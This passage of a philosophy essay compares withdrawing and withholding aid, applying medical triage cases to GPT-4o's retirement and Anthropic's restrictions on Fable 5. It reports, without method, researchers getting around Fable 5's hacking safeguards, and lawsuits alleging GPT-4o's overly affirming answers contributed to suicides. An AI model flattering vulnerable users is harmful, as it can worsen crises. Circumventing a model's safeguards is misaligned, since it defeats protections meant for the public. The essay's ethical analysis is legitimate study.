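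They are right about unconscious patients, but most people who use AI systems can make plans. Their remark about rationing is weaker. A man who doesn't get the dialysis he hoped for is disappointed, but if he moved house for it, he also has to undo the move. Still, plans alone can't explain why the developer would owe more to St Anne's than to the other hospital, which presumably made the same plans. Only St Anne's planned around something this developer supplied.

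Ursin also argues that physicians who start a treatment take on a responsibility towards the patient that they can't easily give up. Wilkinson and colleagues allow that some people may think a doctor owes more to a patient she has admitted than to one she has only heard about by telephone. But they point out that Theo's doctors were looking after him before he got his expensive drug and would keep doing so if it stopped. They also suggest that a specialised panel could make the funding decision, since it isn't clear that a panel would acquire any responsibility by starting the drug.

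If a health service has led Theo's parents to rely on it, referring his case to a panel doesn't seem to remove its obligation to them, just as a developer would still have its obligations to St Anne's if it let its own finance department decide. Wilkinson and colleagues are more persuasive when they add that the panel might have told the family that funding would last only while Theo met the criteria. How much people may reasonably expect depends a good deal on what the provider told them when the help began.

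### The twins and the single respirator

Sulmasy and Sugarman argued in *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?* (1994) that once doctors have begun an effective treatment that a patient needs, she has a claim to keep receiving it. Their example, which Emmerich and Gordjin retell in detail in *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* (2018), concerns infant twins, Prima and Secunda. Both have carbon monoxide poisoning and will die without artificial ventilation, but the hospital has only one respirator. The doctors in effect toss a coin, and Prima gets the respirator.

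Just after the doctors connect Prima to the respirator, the parents arrive and ask them to treat Secunda instead, because she cries less. The respirator has not yet had any effect, so the twins are still in exactly the same condition. The doctors could permissibly have left Prima without the respirator if the coin had landed the other way. Sulmasy and Sugarman reason that if the equivalence thesis is true, the doctors may now take it from her. They think the doctors should refuse, so they conclude that the thesis is not always true.

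Sulmasy and Sugarman base Prima's claim on the philosopher Robert Nozick's principle of original acquisition, which concerns how people can fairly come to hold things that nobody held before. Prima has some entitlement not to have her treatment stopped arbitrarily, although she doesn't own the respirator. Sulmasy and Sugarman accept that this entitlement can give way. In reverse triage, for example, doctors may stop treating a patient whose chance of survival is much lower than that of the patients who are waiting.

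Harris (1994) replied to Sulmasy and Sugarman in a paper with the same title as theirs, *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?* He thinks they have misunderstood Nozick's kind of theory, which doesn't automatically prefer whoever got there first. He also objects that they compare a just decision to withhold with an unjust decision to withdraw. In his view the parents "are not entitled to make an unjust choice", and it would make no difference if they had arrived before the coin toss. Raanan Gillon took a similar position in an editorial published with the exchange, arguing that doctors should not overturn a just decision without sound moral reasons.

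Harris seems right about the example as it stands, because the parents' reason is a bad one whenever they give it. Emmerich and Gordjin change the example so that the two sides' views differ more clearly. In their version, the parents are there from the beginning, and a junior doctor with no other basis for choosing connects Secunda because the parents prefer her. A senior doctor then arrives. Harris's argument seems to allow the senior doctor to toss a coin and, if Prima wins, move the respirator to her. Sulmasy and Sugarman would have to say that Secunda already has a claim, which the senior doctor needs some justification to override.

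Emmerich and Gordijn would let the parents' preference stand in this version. They call it a morally permissible moral mistake, something a person has moral reasons not to do but isn't forbidden to do, such as refusing to return a favour. They would not let the same preference overturn a fair coin toss. The two versions differ in the fairness of the earlier decision, so Emmerich and Gordijn don't think the twins case disproves the equivalence thesis, though they find the thesis a blunt tool for decisions like this.

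A developer could face the senior doctor's problem if it had enough engineers to support the infection warning at only one hospital and gave the place to a friend of its founder. A month later, it might consider a draw among all the hospitals that applied. If having the warning creates a claim to keep it, the friend's hospital has one. If the claim depends on a fair allocation, the hospital has little claim to its place, although its nurses would still need time to return to their old routine. The second view seems better, since otherwise a developer could make its favouritism permanent by acting quickly.

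### Three ventilator scenarios

In *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, McGee and Carter develop the argument using ventilator shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic. They reject the equivalence thesis only for treatment that would help either of two patients.

In Scenario 1, patient A arrives in intensive care with a 20–50% chance of surviving if given the last available ventilator. Before the doctors connect A, patient B arrives with a 50–80% chance. In Scenario 2, the chances are the same, but the doctors have already connected A when B arrives. Someone who would give the ventilator to B in both scenarios might conclude that it makes no difference whether A's treatment has begun.

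McGee and Carter think this conclusion is too quick, because B's better chance may be outweighing a real difference between withholding and withdrawing. If the two patients' chances are made equal, it seems wrong to pass over A in either scenario, since A came first. The verdicts still match, but McGee and Carter think the reasons for them differ. Doctors can withdraw only what they have already provided, so withdrawing a beneficial treatment always reopens an earlier decision to give it to that patient, and that decision was usually fair. When doctors withhold a treatment, they are typically deciding for the first time who should get it.

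In Scenario 3, A and B arrive together, so neither has the advantage of arriving first. Each has a 20–50% chance of survival. The doctors could toss a coin and connect the winner, A, to the ventilator. If they then considered moving it to B, they would again be reopening a fair decision, this time for no reason. McGee and Carter infer that any case of withdrawing the ventilator from A must involve an earlier allocation in A's favour. They think this helps to explain why doctors are more reluctant to withdraw treatment than to withhold it, though they accept that doctors may be right to overcome this reluctance when B is more likely to survive.

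### A refutation or an added factor

To refute the equivalence thesis, McGee and Carter would need a case in which, all else being equal, the doctors may withhold the ventilator from A but may not withdraw it. Scenarios 1 and 2 don't supply one, because once the chances are equal, withholding and withdrawing are both wrong. Scenario 3 comes closer, because the doctors may leave A without the ventilator if A loses the toss but may not take it away after A has won and they have connected it.

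However, suppose A wins the toss but a doctor gives the ventilator to B before anyone connects A. This seems just as unfair to A as disconnecting A a minute after treatment starts, although the doctor has withdrawn nothing. So A's claim comes from winning the toss, and starting treatment adds little to it. Conversely, if a nurse confuses two names and connects A to a ventilator that the doctors had fairly assigned to B, A is receiving treatment but nobody has decided in A's favour. Moving the ventilator to B would then carry out the earlier allocation rather than reopen it.

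A defender of equivalence can therefore accept McGee and Carter's point about prior allocation and treat it as one more way in which other things may not be equal, alongside a changed prognosis or a patient's ownership of an artificial leg. But Wilkinson and Savulescu wanted the thesis to guide doctors who ration intensive care, and those cases nearly always involve a prior allocation. If they accepted this point, they could no longer call a doctor biased just because she would have refused West a bed if he had arrived with East but won't remove him now that he has one.

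The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Since East is much more likely to survive than West, McGee and Carter could agree that the doctor should give East the bed. If East's chance were only slightly better, they might leave West where he is, and so might Wilkinson and Savulescu. They still disagree about how large the gain has to be, and neither side gives a figure in this exchange.

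A prior allocation would at least break ties for the developer. If it can run the infection warning at only one hospital, and a second hospital with the same number of patients applies, the developer should leave the warning at St Anne's. Under the equivalence test, the developer would have no reason to favour either hospital unless it counted the earlier decision as part of the comparison.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

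OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It had released the model in May 2024, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of them protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers.

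Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. But OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said there were no changes "at this time" to the API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

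OpenAI said it had brought back GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. By January, the company said, it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people used.

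The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks. The Decoder notes that it could represent hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users. If it includes people without a subscription, who couldn't select GPT-4o, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer alternatives, a reason the company left out of its announcement. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes eight suits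 alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These allegations don't establish that the model caused the harm.

Some users believed the same model had saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called getting rid of it "evil". His account doesn't establish what caused his recovery either, but it explains why he thought the company was taking away something he needed.

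### What protesters said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025, during the first removal. Two researchers coded every post. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, often for work, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment. Around 6% did both. One creative professional complained that losing the model "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". Another user, who had named the model, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

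These are roughly the plans and attachments one would expect from Ursin's argument. Lai also found that people objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, though Lai treats this result as only suggestive because the group is so small. The link is not very surprising, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.

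Wu's study is much larger and covers both removals, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and Wu allowed up to two types of reason for each post:

| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and the continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the model's responses | 30.6% |
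| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Wu separately coded what people asked for. Of the posts that made an explicit demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for it to restore or keep the model. About 12% called for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute, and 1% called for compensation or another specific remedy.

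Neither study can show how common these feelings were among GPT-4o users, because both sampled only people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with several posts per account on average, so a few frequent posters may have strongly affected the percentages. Wu used GPT-4o mini to code the posts and has checked its coding of reasons against a human reader on only 200 of them, with moderate to good agreement on the main categories. Wu has not yet checked its coding of demands in the same way.

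The studies are better evidence of what people had come to expect than of claims based on an earlier allocation. Very few of the reasons Wu lists resemble A's claim to the ventilator, which is that a fair decision had gone in A's favour. The users mostly complained about losing what they had built around the model, what OpenAI offered in its place, and how the company treated them.

### Whether the newer models were as good

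If the newer models offered everything that users valued in GPT-4o, users would have lost little when OpenAI retired it. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 conversations about emotional difficulties, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10 on six measures.

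Average empathy scores did not differ significantly between GPT-4o (8.73), o4-mini (8.80) and GPT-5-mini (8.83; p = 0.115). GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 compared with 8.41. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But GPT-4o was more cautious than GPT-5-mini about giving advice, scoring 9.70 compared with 9.28 overall, and 9.68 compared with 7.64 in the conversation about panic attacks.

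These results give OpenAI some reason to think a newer model could be safer for a user in danger, but they don't show that the people who missed GPT-4o were mistaken. Keeman and Keeman didn't test GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI said most use had moved to, and their scripted conversations couldn't reproduce months of shared history with one user. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the models were equally empathetic. No human expert checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that developed the scoring system.

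A change that helps users on average can also leave some of them worse off. Someone who relied on GPT-4o to tell her firmly to see a doctor might be worse served by a model that is quicker to offer its own advice, even if that model is better at noticing when other people are suicidal.

### Moving capacity and preventing misuse

McGee and Carter's argument applies to AI systems when a developer takes computing capacity from one group of users to serve another. Suppose the machines that run an old model could serve more people if they ran a new one. The old model's users are then in A's position, and those waiting for the new model are in B's. The developer has already given the capacity to the old model's users, so it should have some reason for taking it away besides the fact that others would like it.

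That reason needn't be very strong. The doctors have only one ventilator, but a developer can often buy more machines, and most people waiting for a chatbot won't die without it. The old model's users also usually get access to the new one, as though the doctors had moved A to a different ventilator. If the new model serves them equally well, the earlier allocation gives them little to complain about.

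It also matters whether the earlier allocation was fair. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying users, which is an ordinary way to sell software, but it would be appalling to assign the last ventilator by who could pay. A subscriber who wants to keep the model for writing stories can appeal to the terms on which he bought it. If someone's safety depends on the model, it is harder to see why having paid should give her a stronger claim than an equally vulnerable person who couldn't afford to.

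OpenAI's stated wish to concentrate on its more popular models is partly a reallocation of this kind, though it spoke of moving attention rather than machines. But OpenAI was also reportedly worried about harm, and if it retired GPT-4o because the model was dangerous to some users, it wasn't taking the model from one user to give it to another. Sulmasy and Sugarman limit the claim to continued treatment to patients who need it and for whom it works, so a user whom the model was making ill would have no such claim. But the same model may have been helping another user, and OpenAI might not have been able to tell the two users apart.

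A restriction to prevent misuse is even less like the ventilator cases. If a developer blocks a system's ability to find weaknesses in computer networks because criminals are using it, nobody else receives that ability. The people the restriction protects want their networks kept safe from break-ins, not a turn with the system. A developer facing serious misuse needn't consider which customer signed up first, just as a hospital wouldn't consider which patient arrived first before shutting down a ventilator that was leaking dangerous gas into the next ward.

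But the plans of the hospital security engineer who had been using that ability are just as hard to change whether the developer wants the machines for something else or wants to stop criminals. So Ursin's argument from plans still applies where McGee and Carter's argument from prior allocation doesn't. It may not justify keeping the ability on, but it gives the developer a reason to help the engineer find another way to protect the hospital.

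### What restoring a model does

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it resolved much of the protesters' complaint but gave them better grounds for a later one. The first time, they could say that the company had removed the model without warning. By the autumn, they could add that OpenAI had heard why they wanted the model and had decided to let them keep it, and that its chief executive had repeated that decision.

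A promise can entitle people to expect something even if they doubt they will get it, just as a tenant is entitled to expect repairs from a landlord who is always late with them. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, so perhaps no sensible user after August would have counted on it lasting, but Altman's assurance could still entitle users to expect it to. Users who did more with the model because of that assurance had a stronger complaint than those who would have used it anyway.

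OpenAI's promise didn't have to be permanent. Evidence that the model was harming people could have justified breaking the promise much more easily than the model's small share of daily users could. If that evidence was an important reason for the retirement, OpenAI owed users an explanation of it, partly because those still relying on the model could have used the information.

If every restoration is treated as a new commitment, a company that expects this might refuse to restore anything. It can avoid the problem by saying how long the restored access will last. For example, it could offer existing users the kind of grandfather clause that Strand and colleagues describe, but with a stated end date, as in a time-limited trial. If OpenAI had said in August that GPT-4o would return for six months, subscribers would have had much less ground for complaint in February.

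### What notice and replacement do

Users of GPT-4o got no useful warning in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in January 2026. The value of notice depends on what a person can do with it. In two weeks a writer can probably test a new model on her old drafts and rewrite her instructions. Somebody who regards the model as a friend can't replace it in that time, but may still value the warning. One user Lai quotes wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to the model.

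Notice alone doesn't help someone who has no alternative. If doctors tell a patient on Monday that they will disconnect her ventilator on Friday, the warning helps her only if another hospital can take her. Two weeks might be enough for St Anne's to put more nurses on the wards, but not to retrain those who are out of practice at spotting infections. A reasonable notice period therefore depends on how long users need to make themselves safe, which a developer can't work out from its own release schedule.

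Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. If a developer announced that in two weeks it would block a tool for breaking into networks, criminals would have two weeks to use it. The developer might have to block the tool immediately for most people, while giving more time, or some other help, to hospitals and other customers it can identify.

A good replacement can protect users better than advance notice, because it can leave them with nothing to rearrange. If a rival's equally accurate warning starts at St Anne's the moment the developer's stops, the patients are as safe as before. The hospital might still object that nobody consulted it, but it couldn't say that the developer had left the wards unprotected. Wu's study suggests that protesters reasoned similarly. Among posts that asked for a fairer transition, 48% also gave the lack of an equivalent alternative as a reason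 for keeping GPT-4o.

The user who had lost Rui wanted that particular model, so no replacement would satisfy him, even one that did the same things. Lai thinks companies should plan for such endings, such as by keeping archives, offering optional access to old models, or letting people carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. These seem fair to ask of a company that has encouraged the attachment. It would be much harder to argue that the attachment obliges the company to run the model for as long as anybody wants it.

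Programmers fared somewhat better than ordinary users because they could still use GPT-4o through the API after 13 February. But four days later, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that was updated to match the model in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. People with enough technical skill could therefore keep talking to a version of GPT-4o, though not quite the one removed from ChatGPT.

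## Whose aid is stopped, and who stops it

OpenAI itself decided when to retire GPT-4o. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government had just forbidden it to serve foreign nationals, so it is less clear whose decision ended the help. McMahan and Woollard both think people who stop aid they are providing usually only allow harm, but they are much less forgiving of an outsider who stops that aid.

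Anthropic restricted Fable 5 in three ways in just over three weeks. It blocked nearly all questions about biology from the first day, then shut the model off, then brought it back with a stricter filter on computer security.

### Biology questions at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few partners Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for defensive computer security work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. When a classifier detected biology, the request went to a less capable model (a fallback).

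Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. The same knowledge is often useful for medicine, since scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The company couldn't yet reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, so it blocked both. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

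Suppose that in June a woman asks Fable 5 about her blood test, and the weaker model answers instead and misses a sign of serious illness. Anthropic has withheld Fable 5's help from her rather than withdrawn it, because no member of the public had ever received biology help from this model. On both McMahan's and Woollard's accounts, the company allowed whatever harm followed. On the middle view, her complaint is fairly weak, because she had made no plans around the missing ability and nobody had promised it to her.

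A defender of the equivalence thesis would give Anthropic no credit for blocking the ability at launch instead of removing it later. If the danger of biological weapons justified refusing her in June, it would also have justified removing the ability in September, other things being equal. If the danger didn't justify refusing her, the company can't excuse the refusal by saying that it never switched the ability on.

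Questions about blood tests have little to do with the danger itself. Anthropic knew it was blocking many harmless questions, and did so because it couldn't tell them from dangerous ones. That reason weakens as its classifier improves. On 7 August the company introduced a retrained version that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the update did little for people who develop drugs.

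The 85% figure counts fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many people had received a worse answer from the weaker model, and some of them probably got a good one. But the update changes how one should classify a future restriction. If Anthropic brought back the old filter next year, a doctor who had used Fable 5 for clinical questions since August would lose help she was receiving, while a toxicologist would lose nothing.

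### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

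The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to the company denied this, and said that officials had first asked it, without giving details, to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

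Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter contained no specifics and that the workaround had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that further tests showed several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw in one case, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

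If those tests are sound, they largely resolve the worry about this workaround, but not Lutnick's broader worry that foreign intelligence services might find a better one or get hold of Mythos 5. The government's case is harder to assess. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders depended on leaks and Anthropic's own account. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one.

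Many computer security experts thought the order would make break-ins more likely. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

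Their complaint is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it had designed Fable 5's safeguards to block much of that work. And if weaker models can find the flaws described in Amazon's report, as Anthropic claims, defenders could still find them without Fable 5. The partners using Mythos 5 probably lost the most. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences.

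The defenders didn't own the models that the executives described as "taken away". The models ran on computers belonging to Anthropic or to cloud companies, so on Woollard's account, Anthropic took nothing that belonged to the defenders when it suspended the service. McMahan would also say that Anthropic merely allowed any break-ins that the defenders could otherwise have prevented.

### The users whom the order did not cover

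The order applied to foreign nationals, wherever they were. An American engineer using Fable 5 in Ohio could lawfully have kept access, but she lost it the same night as everyone else. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

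The government seems to have played a part, along with Anthropic, in withdrawing the engineer's aid, and not only the foreigners'. Suppose a court orders a hospital to stop giving oxygen to certain patients, but one valve supplies the whole ward and the staff can't tell which patients the court meant, so they close the valve. Although the court gave no order about the other patients, it seems to have had something to do with their deaths.

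The hospital may still have a choice to make the next morning, when it can check the patients' names. Similarly, Anthropic could hardly have done anything else on Friday evening without breaking the law, but it could perhaps have begun asking customers for proof of citizenship later. The longer it went without trying, the more the Americans' loss would have been its own decision. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the company as choosing to switch the models off instead of trying to enforce a nationality rule selectively.

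Anthropic may have had less freedom than that suggests. It restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations only after the government approved this on 26 June. One likely reason is that American companies employ foreigners. An American engineer may share an account and a codebase with colleagues whom the order covered, so checking her passport wouldn't have solved her employer's problem.

Whatever alternatives Anthropic had, it still ended its own service, for both the Americans and the foreigners. On McMahan's account, it therefore allowed harm to both groups. The shutdown went further than the order required, which bears on whether it was justified and, in particular, on how hard Anthropic should have tried to restore the Americans' access.

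### A provider acting under orders

Bronner distinguishes a doctor who stops providing treatment from an interloper who stops someone else from providing it. By that standard, the government was an interloper. It didn't build or run Fable 5, and it can't claim to have acted on Anthropic's behalf or as part of its team, because the company publicly objected.

If Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 on its own initiative, it would have allowed any harm that followed. But a government that forces the same suspension removes protection that someone else was providing, which McMahan normally counts as doing harm. Woollard's account seems to give the same result, since Anthropic owned the model and had authorised its use to protect the people who relied on it.

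The government can be the one that stops the aid even if nobody from the government touched a switch. If a gunman forces a doctor to turn off a ventilator by threatening to shoot her, most people would say that the gunman killed the patient. He differs from the government chiefly in his lack of authority. A health inspector who closes a ward because its ventilators are contaminated also prevents doctors from treating their patients, and she may be saving lives by doing so.

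Authority therefore seems to affect whether an outsider may stop the aid more than it affects whose aid she is stopping. The government's authority here was in doubt. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and Dawn cites an export control expert who said that the department had never used this power before. Other experts noted that companies generally don't export AI models. Customers use them remotely, and the export regulations don't control remote use. If those experts are right, the government looks more like the gunman than the inspector, even if its fears about the model were reasonable.

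The government could find a better defence in Timothy Hall's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hall puts the removal of a barrier in a separate category, called denials of resources. He thinks the moral status of such an act depends largely on who has a right to the resource, and that the rules about such acts don't come from rights that exist before any political order. If so, a valid export law might help determine who is entitled to use a powerful model, and a foreign customer's claim to Fable 5 might then have been limited from the start. The argument is much weaker against the engineer in Ohio, whom no export rule was meant to exclude.

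The equivalence thesis counts against Anthropic's objection that the government was "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Recalling a model with that many users could do great harm, but keeping it from the same people before launch could have harmed them just as much. If the government could have blocked the release for fear of foreign spies, the thesis implies that it could also recall the model for that reason, unless something else had changed.

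A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, on the middle view, the government was reopening its own decision after three days and owed Anthropic a new reason. Amazon's report could have been that reason. The public had only three days to make plans around Fable 5, so an argument based on their expectations doesn't add much.

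Anthropic was more like a doctor whom a court has forbidden to continue treatment. It is hard to see how a company could be an interloper in its own service, although one might think Anthropic became one by acting as the government's instrument, just as an engineer who follows her employer's instructions counts as the employer on McMahan's account. Under threat of prosecution, Anthropic would have had to risk far more to go on helping, which in Kamm's terms strengthens the case for letting it stop. It would have needed a better reason if it had agreed to withdraw Fable 5 when officials merely asked. It appears to have resisted such requests, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

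### The return with a stricter filter

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user sees a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request.

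Suppose Fable 5 helped a programmer on 11 June with a fault in a hospital's record system. In July he makes a similar request, and the classifier sends it to Opus 4.8. He has lost help he used to get, while a colleague who signs up in July and meets the same classifier never had it. Because the model is hosted, McMahan and Woollard would say that Anthropic allows any resulting harm in both cases. Under the equivalence test, the company should ask whether it would have used this classifier if it had first launched Fable 5 in July. The middle view also treats the two programmers almost alike, because the first had used the model for at most three days.

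Anthropic maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, so by its own account the filter that blocks it can't have prevented much harm. A better justification is that accepting a stricter filter helped to bring back the rest of the model, which is a strong reason if the government would otherwise have kept the controls in place. Anthropic says that it developed the filter in close cooperation with the government, so McMahan's idea of people acting as a team fits this restriction better than it fits the suspension, although the government had just threatened to prosecute the company.

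EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes unverified reports that OpenAI closed a number of accounts on 7 November 2026. Some users said they could no longer reach their saved chats. If that is true, OpenAI ended its own aid by refusing to run the model for them, but it also cut them off from their own work. A nurse who had kept her only copy of a treatment protocol in a chat would have a claim to the protocol that she doesn't have to the model. The reports don't establish why the accounts closed or whether the chats were lost for good.

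### Holding back a rescuer

The discussion so far treats Fable 5's help as help that Anthropic gives through a product. One could also say that Fable 5 is the helper, since it answers questions that nobody at Anthropic has read, and that the company only decides whether to let it help. A restriction would then be more like holding back a lifeguard who was about to swim out to someone than like taking back a net.

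The developer's best defence has been that it could end the aid because the aid was its own. A lifeguard's help is hers, even if a company employs her, so a person who holds her back stops someone else's aid. If an AI system can be a rescuer in this sense, a developer that restricts it starts to look like a third party interfering with the system's aid.

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a third category, distinct from killing and letting die. In one of his examples, a rock would have stopped a car heading for a cliff, but somebody moves the rock. Hanser thinks this person harms the driver, unlike someone who fails to put a rock there. Yet he thinks preventing a rescue is no worse than letting someone die, other things being equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes an exception when the resources the victim needs don't belong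 to the agent.

Hanser mostly discusses rocks and similar obstacles, because someone who thwarts a human rescuer has to answer to both the rescuer and the person who dies. If Fable 5 is a tool, Anthropic has to answer only to its users, but if it is a rescuer, Anthropic may also have to answer to Fable 5, provided that Fable 5 can be wronged.

Hanser adds that a person prevents a rescue only if the rescue was going to happen. This condition reverses the order in which the restrictions on Fable 5 seem troubling. The biology filter was the mildest when we thought of the model as a tool, because it took nothing away. But when the woman asked about her blood test, Fable 5 was running and could have answered, and the filter stopped it. Far more people went without help during the suspension, but Fable 5 was not running for the public then, so there was no rescue for Anthropic to prevent.

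Rickless (2011), in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, gives a reason to doubt that the choice between tool and rescuer matters much. He argues that enabling harm, in Foot's sense of removing a barrier to it, is morally equivalent to allowing harm. A lifeguard on her way to a swimmer is arguably a barrier to his drowning, just as a net is to a fall. If Rickless is right, the victim has no stronger complaint when someone holds back a rescuer than when someone fails to help.

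One of his cases concerns a doctor who has just connected a patient to a ventilator and unplugs him to save five others. She seems only to allow the patient's death, but she is also ending treatment that she provided, so McMahan can explain the case equally well. A better test would be a case in which a stranger with no grudge locks a lifeguard in her hut for an hour because he needs her boat to save five people further along the coast, and a swimmer drowns in the meantime. Many of us might forgive the stranger for the swimmer's death and still think that he wronged the lifeguard by locking her up. That suggests that much of what seems especially bad about restraining a rescuer is the wrong done to the rescuer.

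*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015), a reply, criticises the equivalence that Rickless defends. It argues that enabling harm is harder to justify in some cases, including when people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. A swimmer who went into the water because she saw a lifeguard would be an example. But she could have relied on a shark net in the same way, so the objection gives users a stronger complaint even if the system is not an agent.

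### What would make a system a rescuer

The comparison with a lifeguard holds only if a system adopts someone's rescue as its own aim and would keep pursuing it unless someone intervened. Answering a question isn't enough, just as a machine that dispenses medicine when a patient presses a button isn't trying to save anyone. The system that follows one patient's readings overnight is closer, especially if it would call a second nurse when the first didn't respond. But the hospital gave it that task, so the help might be the hospital's own, delivered through the system the way a hospital cares for patients through an agency nurse.

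The system would also have to be able to help without relying on someone else's resources. If a lifeguard can reach a struggling swimmer without her employer's boat, a company that locks her in her hut prevents a rescue she could have carried out herself. If she needs the boat to reach the swimmer, and the company merely refuses to lend it, the company is withholding its own resources. A hosted model is always in this second position because it needs somebody else's machines to run.

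A copy of the model in the hospital's basement wouldn't depend on the developer in this way, and disabling it would be much more like locking the hut. But McMahan's and Woollard's accounts already give reasons to think that disabling it may be doing harm, whether or not the copy is an agent. So the idea of a rescuer adds least in this case, where the hospital's complaint is strongest.

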